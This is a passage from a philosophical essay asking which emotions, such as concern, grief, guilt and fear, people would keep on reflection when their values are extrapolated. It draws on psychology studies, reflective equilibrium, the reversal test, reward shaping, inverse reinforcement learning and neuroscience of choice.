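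Kennett quotes Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who was once with a man sobbing from grief. Sinclair could tell that the man was upset and that there must be some way to help, but did not know what it was. Sinclair found it insulting to be told that failing to understand someone meant not caring about them.

Sinclair was clearly concerned but didn't understand what the man needed, and nothing in the story suggests that Sinclair was unmoved. Later research supports this distinction between concern and understanding. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with autism to boys with psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what other people were thinking, whereas the boys with psychopathic tendencies understood this well but cared less about other people's distress. Autistic people also differ widely from one another. Kennett's comparison therefore shows that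 concern doesn't require understanding others easily, but it doesn't settle whether concern requires shared feeling.

People who cannot feel pain provide a closer test, at least for one kind of suffering. Persson and Savulescu say that such people cannot empathise with pain, because imagining a pain depends on having felt something similar. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported a study of 12 people who had been insensitive to pain from birth. The patients could recognise pain in faces about as well as anyone else, but when they watched footage of accidents without a visible face or audible voice, they tended to underestimate how much the injury hurt. Other people seem to have learned from their own pain how much such injuries hurt, while these patients had to learn it from outward signs.

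Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain, still seems to have concern for people whose pain she can barely imagine. But she has suffered in other ways, so perhaps that taught her what it is like for things to go badly. A person who had never suffered at all might know that people try to avoid pain and still not know what is so bad about it. This ignorance would be a serious defect in someone whose judgement an extrapolation relied on, but someone who remembered pain would not have it, even if they no longer winced at the pain of others.

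### Sympathy Reward

Steven Byrnes, whose idea of Approval Reward appeared in the discussion of guilt, thinks that concern depends on a separate innate drive, which he calls "Sympathy Reward" in *Social drives 1* (2025). It makes a person feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. Merely thinking about a friend in trouble is enough to trigger it. As with Approval Reward, the brain circuit behind Sympathy Reward is a hypothesis.

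Byrnes says that when a reward arrives, the brain gives credit to whatever the person was thinking about just before, and that thing then seems good as an end in itself. If you feel relief whenever your friend recovers from an illness, you come to want your friend to be well. You can then help your friend without thinking about your own relief at all, just as a hungry person wants bread and not a signal in the brain.

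But Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to look away, because it makes another person's suffering unpleasant. They may change the channel, convince themselves that a beggar is doing fine, or start to see the beggar as an enemy or as less than a person. In the Elaine experiment, many of the students who thought she was different from them left when it was easy to leave. Byrnes thinks people keep paying attention to suffering friends partly because of love, anxiety and the wish to be admired for their compassion.

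Sympathy Reward can also lead people to improve someone's feelings even when that conflicts with what the person wants. Byrnes says it gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to interrupt a struggle the friend finds meaningful. In experiments where saving a life conflicted with ending someone's suffering, empathy also led people to give more weight to ending the suffering. Someone who is concerned for a friend wants the friend's whole life to go well, which usually includes respecting the friend's decisions. If shared feeling would lead us to slip the friend the antidepressant and concern would not, few people would want an extrapolation to follow the shared feeling.

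### Does empathy arise by default?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural side effect of how mammals learn and requires no special drive, although evolution may have strengthened it or limited it to friends. Animals cannot experience every situation in advance, so their brains must learn to predict how rewarding a new one will be. They do this by comparing it with situations they already know. "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" have much in common, so a brain that has learned to value the first may also assign some value to the second.

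*Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes's reply, compares tofu with feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta until the first bite. Adults can like one and hate the other because their brains learn to distinguish things with different consequences. Ahmed eating tofu also differs from me eating it, since I taste nothing and stay hungry. If the only rewards come from my own food and comfort, I should soon learn that Ahmed's meals do nothing for me, and any pleasure I took in them at first would disappear, perhaps in early childhood.

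One commenter suggested that a young child's comfort depends on the happiness of the people around it, so concern for them might become a habit. Byrnes replied that people drop many childhood habits once their situation changes. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

Byrnes's argument is convincing against the simplest version of Millidge's theory. Something must keep people from unlearning their feelings for others, and Byrnes acknowledges that a specific evolved mechanism could protect the spillover Millidge describes. But the argument doesn't show that this mechanism is Sympathy Reward. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another version of the spillover story. Early humans predicted one another by using their own brains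 as a model, and this modeling never became fully separate from their own feelings, so they winced when a rock fell on someone else's toe. The page adds that aliens might form alliances by calculating how closely they were related, and that an AI has no human brain to use as a model.

If concern rests on a mechanism of this kind, it is contingent, so creatures as intelligent as we are might not have it. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that every sufficiently intelligent mind will be kind. But neither this contingency nor an evolutionary function makes concern a means to something else, just as a woman who met her husband only because she missed a train can still love him for his own sake.

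### What friends want from each other

The evidence so far favours the view that concern is valuable for its own sake and shared feeling is a way of producing and guiding it. The Dish's *We Shouldn't Feel Each Other's Pain?* (2014) quotes Bloom's example of a friend whose child has drowned. An empathetic person would feel the friend's sorrow as fully as possible, while a compassionate person would feel love for the friend and want to help, without having to mirror the anguish.

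Suppose two people visit the bereaved friend, Clara. Both cook, answer the telephone and stay the night. One is kind and entirely calm, and the other cries with her. Clara may well feel closer to the one who cries. Zaki describes research in which people felt closer to helpers who responded emotionally, and other research in which helpers who showed emotion seemed more sincere. This could mean tears are valuable only as a sign of concern. If so, Clara would have no reason to prefer them once she was certain both friends cared about her equally.

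She might still prefer them. When someone we love dies, part of what we want from friends is not to be alone in finding it terrible. Clara would also be hurt to learn that her friend had faked the tears to comfort her, even if it had worked. It matters to her that her friend is really moved, and cooking for her can't replace that.

Clara wants a friend who is sad for her, which is what Darwall expects of anyone who cares about her. This is not quite an argument for mirroring, since a friend who felt all of her anguish would be too distraught to comfort her. Bloom could accept that caring involves such sadness, because his idea of compassion includes love. But then, for many people, concern includes being moved by what happens to another person, as well as wishing them well and having the energy to act on that wish. An extrapolation that kept only the wish would lose part of what these people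 value.

The division also leaves out shared happiness. Nearly all the experiments are about people in pain, where shared feeling has an obvious downside and an obvious use. Suppose that Clara, years later, adopts a girl and telephones two friends. Neither needs to do anything for her. One is satisfied that Clara's life is going well, and the other is so happy that she can hardly speak. The second friend's joy does not make Clara any safer or better cared for, but most people would want to have a friend like her and to be one.

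## Which emotions would people keep on reflection?

Most people would rather have a friend who is overjoyed at their good news than one who is calmly satisfied. This is a first reaction, though, and people often change their minds when they notice that two of their judgements conflict. Suppose that Marta believes pain is worth having only if it does some good. She also believes that a man who felt no sadness on the day his wife died would lack something important, even if sadness could not help anyone. She has to give up one of these beliefs, or find a principle that explains why grief can be worth having when it does no good but a headache can't.

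John Rawls described this kind of adjustment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgements, meaning those they hold confidently and formed under good conditions, and look for principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. It is narrow if people have only made their own principles and judgements fit each other, and wide if they have also considered rival principles and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that a wide equilibrium should include background theories, such as psychological ones, and that these need some support apart from the judgements they help to test. Marta would therefore have to learn how grief affects people, as well as consider whether she approves of it.

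Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One addict wants the drug but also wants to be free of the craving, while another is content to want it. Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred is one of these higher-order desires. They deserve scrutiny too, since they can rest on mistakes. Huckleberry Finn thinks his sympathy for Jim is a weakness, but he might not think so if he stopped believing that slavery was right.

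### Supplying the effects another way

These ideas add reflection to the earlier test of replacing a trait and asking whether anything of value is missing. An emotional trait counts as a terminal value for a person if they would still want it after learning the relevant facts, reflecting on them, and knowing that something else would supply all its useful effects. A man who would stay quick-tempered only because his colleagues respect it does not value his temper for its own sake. He can test whether that is his only reason by imagining that they would respect him just as much without it and asking whether he would still want it.

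The test can miss a terminal value if we look only at what the person would choose. Someone might decide that an emotion was good in itself but too painful to keep. It is better to ask whether they would consider giving it up a loss.

People also find it hard to believe in a perfect substitute. If a mother refuses to let a device replace her fear for her child because she suspects it will break, we learn about her trust in devices but nothing about the value of fear.

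### The wish to be able to grieve

Grief is a good case for the test because it hurts so much and cannot bring anyone back. In *Love and Death*, the philosopher Moller (2007) draws on research by the psychologist George Bonanno and others on people who have lost a spouse or partner. Many of them, and in some studies most, are distressed only briefly and soon function about as well as before. In one study, nearly half the participants did not become even mildly depressed. In another, bereaved people had significantly more symptoms of depression than a comparison group two months after the death, but not later. Around a tenth of bereaved people feel much better than they did before the death. Bonanno's group thinks that quick recovery usually comes from resilience rather than denial. Some people never recover, however, and the surviving partner's own risk of death rises sharply at first.

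Recovering quickly sounds like good news, yet it troubles many people. They may suspect that anyone who recovers in two months was never much in love. Moller rejects this because people who recover quickly were often willing to make great sacrifices for their partners. Academics who fail to get tenure also recover faster than they expect, even though they wanted it badly.

Moller finds two better reasons to regret recovering quickly from a loved one's death. First, people who imagine their partner doing fine without them may conclude that they matter less than they thought, as a baseball player might if his team played just as well after he left. Second, people can know that someone has died without really taking it in, and taking it in seems to require feeling, so a widower who is cheerful after two months may no longer grasp how much he has lost. Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of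 Resilience*, replies that this second concern is real, but that we are dismayed mainly because we will stop caring for the person we loved. *Love, Grief, and Resilience* (2023) defends quick recovery against objections like these.

Suppose Marta's husband, Leo, dies, and a doctor offers her a treatment that would end her grief by the next morning. If she took it, her friends would still keep her company, and she would still think carefully about how to live alone. Many people in her position would refuse. We can find out what they want to keep by changing the offer.

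They do not seem to want the pain for itself. If another treatment made Marta forget Leo but gave her equally strong pain that wasn't about anything, nobody would think it had preserved what was valuable in her grief.

Insight seems to explain more of the refusal, but not all of it. Suppose the treatment let her grieve for one hour each year, enough to remind her fully of what she had lost. Someone who cared only about insight might accept this, but many people who refused the original offer would probably refuse this one too. Importance is more Leo's concern than hers. He may have wanted to matter to her, though many dying people sincerely tell their partners not to grieve for long.

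Finally, suppose the treatment left her love for Leo as strong as ever, so that she thought of him every day with warmth and gratitude but without sadness. Some people would now accept it. Others would say that if she still loves him and wants him to be alive, his death is bound to hurt. For them, wanting to be able to grieve means wanting to go on loving someone who has died, and they cannot separate the sadness from the love, so grief passes the test as part of love.

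Even these people may not want to grieve for as long as possible. Moller imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as strongly after fifty years as after half an hour, and almost nobody would want to be like them. He also doesn't conclude that we should recover more slowly, since the reasons to regret recovering quickly may be weaker than the reasons to be glad of it. Marta could refuse to be cured overnight and still hope to feel much better in a year.

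### What people say they would change

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking of 19 traits, with reflexes at the bottom and empathy and kindness at the top. Emotional recovery came eighth from the top, above self-control and memory. Carter's *Putting a Price on Empathy* (2015) reports that only 13% of participants were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures for any of the traits.

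These people refused more empathy and kindness, which is different from refusing to have less. They may have thought they were already kind enough, or that kindness from a pill would not really be theirs. Their answers also depended on wording. When an advertisement said a drug would enable a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people were more interested in the drug, and Riis and colleagues no longer found that they preferred to change less fundamental traits. Carter notes that this test used social comfort, so the same slogan might not work for kindness.

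Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, studied the related question of which mental changes make someone seem like a different person. They ran five online studies with 148, 209, 318, 118 and 79 Americans. In the first, participants read about a man named Jim who had a partial brain transplant after an accident, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost the memories of his life, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. In the second, participants imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated the change from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (someone completely different). Losing empathy for suffering scored 64%, losing anxiety 54%, and losing memories of commuting to work 22%.

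A trait can be central to who someone is without being worth having. The highest score in that study, 74%, was for a pill that removed psychopathy, a trait few people would want to keep. So the study doesn't show that people value empathy more than anxiety for its own sake.

The general finding about morality and identity seems sound, as Feldman and Wong successfully replicated it in 2025 (FORRT, *The essential moral self*). But people's ideas about identity are partly moral judgements. In another 2025 replication, by Lee and Feldman, people thought that morally good changes reflected someone's "true self" more than morally bad ones did (FORRT, *Value Judgments and the True Self*). When people say that kindness belongs to their true self, they may only mean that they approve of it.

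These results don't show which traits people would keep on reflection. The researchers did not teach participants what each trait does, give them arguments against their first answers, or ask them to imagine a substitute for the trait's effects. Someone whose answer changes with an advertising slogan has not reached a reflective equilibrium. The averages also combine people who might disagree after reflection, but the test is what a particular person would want.

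### Would more guilt be better?

People may want to keep an emotion only because they already have it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for how things are now. They describe a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. The two groups are unlikely to have had opposite tastes by chance.

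To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test, in which someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a trait considers whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. A trait can have many possible levels, and usually only a few are better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be surprising if we were already at one of those few.

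Their main example is intelligence, but the test applies to guilt too. Suppose Ruth, who felt guilty about making Tom miss his interview, thinks people would treat each other worse if they felt less guilt. We could then ask her whether it would be good if they felt more. She may answer that people would then lose sleep over small things. This is a good reason to think the best level is somewhere between none and a great deal, but it doesn't show that the present level is best. People also vary widely in how guilty they feel, so it's unlikely that everyone has the level that is best for them.

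Ruth could reply that evolution has already produced roughly the best level. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the heart relative to the body. But natural selection favours reproduction rather than good lives, and our surroundings have changed a lot since the Stone Age. If Kurth is right that guilt is a cultural invention, selection may not have set its level.

A better reply is that people adjust one another's guilt. Parents try to make a careless child feel worse about hurting others, and friends try to talk an anxious adult out of blaming herself. These efforts could bring guilt close to the level people approve of. They could also push it too high, since parents, partners and churches sometimes benefit from making others feel guilty.

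Change itself can also cause problems. The United States has kept its old units of measurement partly because switching to metric would be expensive, whether or not metric is better. Similarly, Ruth's friends know roughly how she will feel if she lets them down, and a sudden change would make her harder to understand. But they would have to get used to the change only once, and a better level of guilt would benefit her and them for years.

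Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, the double reversal test, helps to set these costs aside. Imagine a poison in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent treatment would cancel its effect. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally unless they prevent it. It would be absurd to put the poison back. Anyone who agrees has a reason to want the treatment even if nobody had poisoned the water.

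Now suppose that the poison dulls guilt and the treatment restores it, so people feel more guilt after treatment than they do today. Many would want to reverse the treatment, especially those who already blame themselves too much, and the test gives them no reason to want more guilt. Someone who would welcome the increase has a reason to want more guilt now.

But preferring what one has isn't always a mistake. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. They may have been biased, or they may have grown attached to their gifts, which would not be irrational. Bostrom and Ord set such attachments aside because they want to know which changes would have good consequences, not what people like. But an extrapolation starts from what people care about, so it can't dismiss Ruth's attachment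 to her conscience so easily. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can have good reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a somewhat better one, as people do with a grandmother's ring.

### Judging emotions by emotions

Even someone free of status quo bias has to judge emotions with the emotions they have. Marta is horrified at the idea of waking up cheerful the day after Leo's death, and her horror presumably comes from the same disposition to grieve that she is trying to assess. Moller imagines another group, the Super-resilient, who would make great sacrifices for their partners but get over a partner's death at once and see what is on television. Each group approves of roughly the amount of grief it feels. The Super-resilient pity us for our weeks of grief, while the Sub-resilient think we are shallow for recovering at all.

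Rawls's description of considered judgements offers some protection, because he set aside judgements people make when upset or frightened. Marta should not decide about grief in the first hour after Leo's death. But a calm Marta is still disposed to grieve, and past feelings have shaped many of her calm judgements. She also can't solve the problem by ignoring her emotions altogether. Moller points to evidence that people with severely impaired emotions struggle with even simple decisions, because nothing seems to matter more than anything else.

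She also can't assume that her judgements should overrule her emotions whenever they disagree. Thomason's *How Should We Feel about Recalcitrant Emotions?* describes a man who survived an attack by a rabid dog and now fears even Fido, a dog he knows is harmless. Many philosophers call such fear irrational, but Thomason thinks his experience gives him some reason to be uneasy around dogs. People have also left places because they felt uneasy, without any concrete evidence of danger, and the places really were unsafe. Thomason concludes that we can't decide how to regard an emotion just from its conflict with our judgement. We first have to work out how the emotion relates to our sense of who we are.

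Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually reply that this circularity is harmless. Many of them are coherentists, who think beliefs gain support by fitting together rather than by resting on a foundation that needs no support. We also use our senses to correct our senses. When a stick looks bent in water, we run a hand along it or lift it out and look again. Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others.

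Marta can examine her grief in this way by considering how she felt about earlier deaths, what she would want for a bereaved friend, and what people who grieve more or less than she does say about their lives. Her disposition to grieve will influence some of these judgements, but it won't determine all of them.

People also reject emotions they still have, so not every emotion guarantees its own approval. Thomason discusses a man who is pleased that a journal rejected a colleague's paper but thinks his pleasure is wrong. Visitors who are terrified on the Skywalk may wish they were not. The test is therefore more informative when someone rejects an emotion they still have, because they have probably found something wrong with it. If they approve of it, they may be right, or the emotion may have influenced their verdict. Marta's view would have stronger support if people who had lost the capacity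 to grieve, and remembered having it, also thought they had lost something good.

Richard Brandt objected, however, that reflective equilibrium may only rearrange people's prejudices. A proud man might despise weakness, enjoy revenge and believe in a code of honour that praises him for both. His feelings and principles are coherent, so he might consider every objection and still see no reason to change. Where people end up may also depend on which emotions they change first.

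### Pearce and the defenders of painful emotions

Two people can therefore reflect equally well and reach different conclusions. The philosopher David Pearce argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. People would still move between different degrees of well-being, because constant, equal bliss would give them no signals to act on. A drop from great happiness to lesser happiness would warn and guide them as pain does now. His proposal applies the test of supplying an emotion's effects another way to every kind of suffering. Pearce expects that once something else provides the benefits of suffering, we will have no good reason to keep it.

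The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni claim that some painful emotions are not only useful but can also have final value for the person who feels them. They make this claim in *Feel Bad, Live Well!*, the University of Geneva plan for a research project they led from 2018 to 2021. On their view, an emotion is both a good or bad feeling and an evaluation of something in the world or in oneself, so it can be a form of knowledge, understanding or virtue. Their main examples are anger and guilt.

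Suppose Marta lives in Pearce's future when Leo dies. Her happiness falls sharply, and she notices the loss, honours him and changes her plans, but she still feels better than most people do today on a good day. Pearce would say that nothing valuable is missing. A defender of grief could answer that Marta can tell from the drop in her happiness that things have become worse, but she doesn't experience his death as terrible. Pearce might reply that she already knows it is terrible and acts accordingly, so feeling worse would only make her suffer.

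More facts about grief would not obviously settle this. Pearce starts from the judgement that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, and the defender from the judgement that some things deserve a painful response. Pearce can explain away the defender's judgement by saying that people have learned to admire a pain they could never escape, and the defender can say that Pearce has mistaken a way of understanding loss for a mere sensation. Both could be consistent, well informed and free of status quo bias.

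However, they disagree about less than it first seems. Someone can value guilt or grief without valuing migraines, torture or severe depression, and there may be nobody who defends most of the suffering that Pearce wants to end. They could also agree that each person should decide whether to keep the capacity for grief. But this would not satisfy everyone, because people also care about each other's emotions. If Leo wants Marta to be sad when he dies, keeping his own capacity for grief won't make that happen.

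## Can behaviour or brain data show which emotions are ends?

Pearce and the defenders of grief could reflect for years and still disagree about whether a painful emotion can be worth having for its own sake. Evidence that does not rely on people's opinions of their own emotions might help. Researchers in value learning look for such evidence in people's choices. They try to infer what people value from data about them, usually so that a machine can act on those values. Other researchers look for evidence in the brain.

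Both groups make heavy use of reward functions, the scoring rules from Byrnes's account of guilt. An emotion such as fear or curiosity would add or subtract points under such a rule. Those points might change what is best for a learning agent, or they might only help it find what was already best, in which case the emotion would be scaffolding.

### A curious bird

The obvious way to make a machine achieve a goal is to reward it for achieving that goal and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where this fails badly. They simulated a bird that lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could not see it until it stood on the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.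 The researchers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Over 200 simulated lives, the average number depended heavily on what earned the bird points:

| Source of points | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and doing something new | 408.7 |

The bird planned its moves using a model learned from experience. The model used only the bird's current situation, not which corridors it had just searched, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had already eaten them. When the bird earned points only for eating, it usually got stuck after about one worm. The most successful version gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something the bird had not done recently as to eating, which kept the bird moving between corridors.

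A bird that understood its world perfectly would not have needed this curiosity, so to the researchers curiosity was only a means. But the bird's own reward function rewarded novelty directly, so the bird would have kept exploring even where that brought it fewer worms. Yudkowsky uses the term "godshatter" to describe the same gap between what selection favoured and what people want. Even if human curiosity exists to make up for our ignorance, we may still value it for itself.

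### Fear of a ledge

Extra rewards can also distract a learner from its goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that gained points for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without causing this problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls their result "a significant breakthrough".

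Their method, reward shaping, gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its extra rewards add up to

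[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, and each later potential cancels in the same way. As long as the potentials stay within some limit, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Every plan gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan doesn't change.

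Suppose a creature lives near a ledge. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 far from the ledge and −5 near it. Approaching the ledge changes the creature's score by 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, and retreating changes it by 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 5. We can think of these changes as fear and relief. The relief comes one step later, so it counts for only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the outset, and the round trip nets zero. The total is still zero if the creature waits at the ledge, because each step there adds 0.5, exactly enough to make up for the delay in the relief.

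Suppose that berries worth 3 grow at the ledge. An ideal planner fetches them whether or not it has this fear, because the fear cancels out. A young creature that looks only one step ahead expects 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and stays away, which may save its life if it hasn't yet learned which ledges crumble. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards learns in the same way as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good each situation is. The creature's fear therefore serves as scaffolding, working like an inborn guess that ledges are bad, which experience gradually corrects.

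Human fear probably doesn't cancel out completely. Suppose that each visit to the ledge subtracts 4 points for fear and no relief afterwards restores them. The trip is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, so even an ideal planner stays at home. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged in every environment, and there is no reason to expect human fear to follow their formula exactly.

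Even so, a fear can change what is best without being something people value for its own sake. The creature gives up its berries to avoid fear, just as a tourist may stay off the Skywalk to avoid an hour of terror. We can conclude that being terrified is bad for the tourist, but not that the tourist wants to remain able to feel terror.

### Guessing rewards from choices

Someone watching the ideal planner fetch its berries could not tell whether it had the kind of fear that cancels. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, always faces this kind of uncertainty. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out which reward functions would make a given behaviour the best one. A function that scores everything as zero is always among them, because every behaviour then does equally well. Doubling every score also leaves the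 best behaviour unchanged.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that don't affect the best behaviour, and explains that this ambiguity matters for some uses but not others. A hunter predicting where the creature will be tomorrow can ignore a fear that cancels out, but someone deciding whether the fear should survive extrapolation needs to know about it.

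An observer could learn more by watching agents under varied conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021) consider agents that choose better options more often but not always, so their choices reveal how strong their preferences are. If agents with the same rewards have two different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, the observer can work out the rewards up to an added constant.

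The ledge example shows why impatience helps. A second creature with the same fear and relief (−4.5 and 5) but a discount factor of 0.5 would value the relief at only 2.5, so it would lose 2 points on a round trip. If the berries were worth 1, only the first, more patient creature would fetch them. Without the fear, both would.

A different environment can also help if the fear responds to the act of stepping forward. On ice, where half of these steps fail, the creature would lose 4.5 on the failed steps and get nothing back for them. But if the fear responds only to getting closer, it cancels out on ice too, and the observer would need to vary the creature's patience.

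These conditions are hard to arrange with people. Nobody can set a person's discount factor, and impatient people may also have different fears from patient people. People also make mistakes, so an observer has to know how their preferences lead to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses that this relationship is very complex in humans, so the observer's model of it will usually be wrong.

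Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour can fit opposite accounts of what a person wants. Suppose a father often shouts at his son and apologises afterwards. He may want a peaceful home and lose control of himself, or he may want to shout and apologise only to keep his wife from complaining. We could even reverse all the desires we attribute to him and say he always achieves the opposite of what he wants, which would fit everything he does just as well as saying he always achieves what he wants. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations like this one can be just as simple as sensible ones.

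Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what people want or when they make mistakes, and that they cannot get these assumptions from behaviour alone. The claim that Fred's hatred leads him away from what he really wants is one such assumption, and we could not tell whether it is true from even a complete record of his actions.

One practical solution is to start from a list of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated agents, including some that choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The method learns what each listed value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. But it won't show that people value the capacity for grief unless someone puts that on the list.

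### Subtracting the useful effects

People often infer each other's values without seeing any relevant behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the stranger presumably wants to stay healthy. We hold many of our values because of other values in this way, so a machine could infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour.

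De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

The first term, r(*o*), is the value the outcome has in itself. Each Impact term is the difference the outcome makes to the expected value of something else the person cares about. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as a loss of 100 and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss would fall from 20 to 8, so the impact is 12. If being vaccinated is worth only 12 to her, r(*o*) is zero and the vaccination is purely a means.

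A machine that only watched Miriam get her injection might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx points out that inverse reinforcement learning, strictly speaking, recovers people's overall preferences, but we would need r(*o*) to know what they value for its own sake.

In principle, we could do the same subtraction for an emotion. Suppose Ruth's capacity for guilt is worth 10 to her, and its effects on her promises, apologies and friendships account for 7. The remaining 3 might be terminal value, or it might come from a useful effect we left out, such as making her a better judge of other people's excuses. Imagining a perfect substitute has the same weakness. The total of 10 is also hard to measure, because nobody can yet buy or sell a capacity for guilt, and Ruth has never had to choose whether to keep hers.

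The subtraction may be more useful for showing that an emotion is a means. If Ruth's fear of dogs were worth no more to her than the bites it prevents, and nobody could find a hidden drawback that might be offsetting some further value, we would have good reason to call the fear a means.

### Three systems for making choices

If people's choices mix ends, habits and mistakes, perhaps we could separate these in the brain. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012) describes a theory, drawn from a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, in which three brain systems assign values to options.

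The model-based system predicts where each action will lead and values it by how good the results would be. The model-free system stores how well an action has worked in the past. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and somebody then poisons the cheese, the stored value of pressing stays high until the rat learns from new experience. The Pavlovian system produces inborn responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from threats, even when they do no good. Wayne Hershberger reported in 1986 that chicks kept chasing a bowl of food that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

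Muehlhauser thought he might, on reflection, accept only the model-based system's values as his own, because the other two systems seemed to be approximations that evolved because full planning takes too much computation. Keeping only these values could also make coherent extrapolated volition easier to carry out, since they look more like the utilities in a simple model of choice. He was tentative about the idea and admitted that nobody knew how the three systems combine or whether the model-based system's preferences are consistent.

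The proposal gives the result that most visitors to the Skywalk would want. It drops their terror, which looks like an inborn response to height, and keeps their belief that the glass will hold, which belongs to the model-based system.

Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was so convenient. He imagined someone gleefully pointing out afterwards that "love and friendship were actually in the other two".

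This worry is reasonable because planning alone does not supply a goal. One reader of Muehlhauser's post asked where the model-based system gets its terminal goals, and Dayan's chapter allows that all three systems might share one set of values for outcomes and differ only in how they use it. The three systems are therefore different ways of calculating and do not correspond to ends and means. Suppose a father works out how to pay for his daughter's education. His planning is model-based, but the love that makes her future matter to him may have begun with an inborn response to a crying baby, much as Byrnes thinks that concern grows from an innate drive. If we threw out everything that came from the Pavlovian system, his plan might no longer have a purpose.

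### Salt levers and piglets

Experiments have also made the boundaries between the three systems less clear. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses a study of rats by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Whenever one lever came out of the wall, the rats got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. They learned to turn away from that lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever came out before a squirt of sugar water, and the rats approached that lever and nibbled it.

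The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats rushed to sniff and nibble it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever, although they had not yet tasted salt in this new state. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change.

A stored value could not explain this, since every earlier experience with the salt lever had been unpleasant. The rats must have known that the lever predicted salt and responded to what their bodies now needed. Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian responses can be model-based too, though not always, since animals sometimes keep approaching a cue after the food it predicts has become worthless to them.

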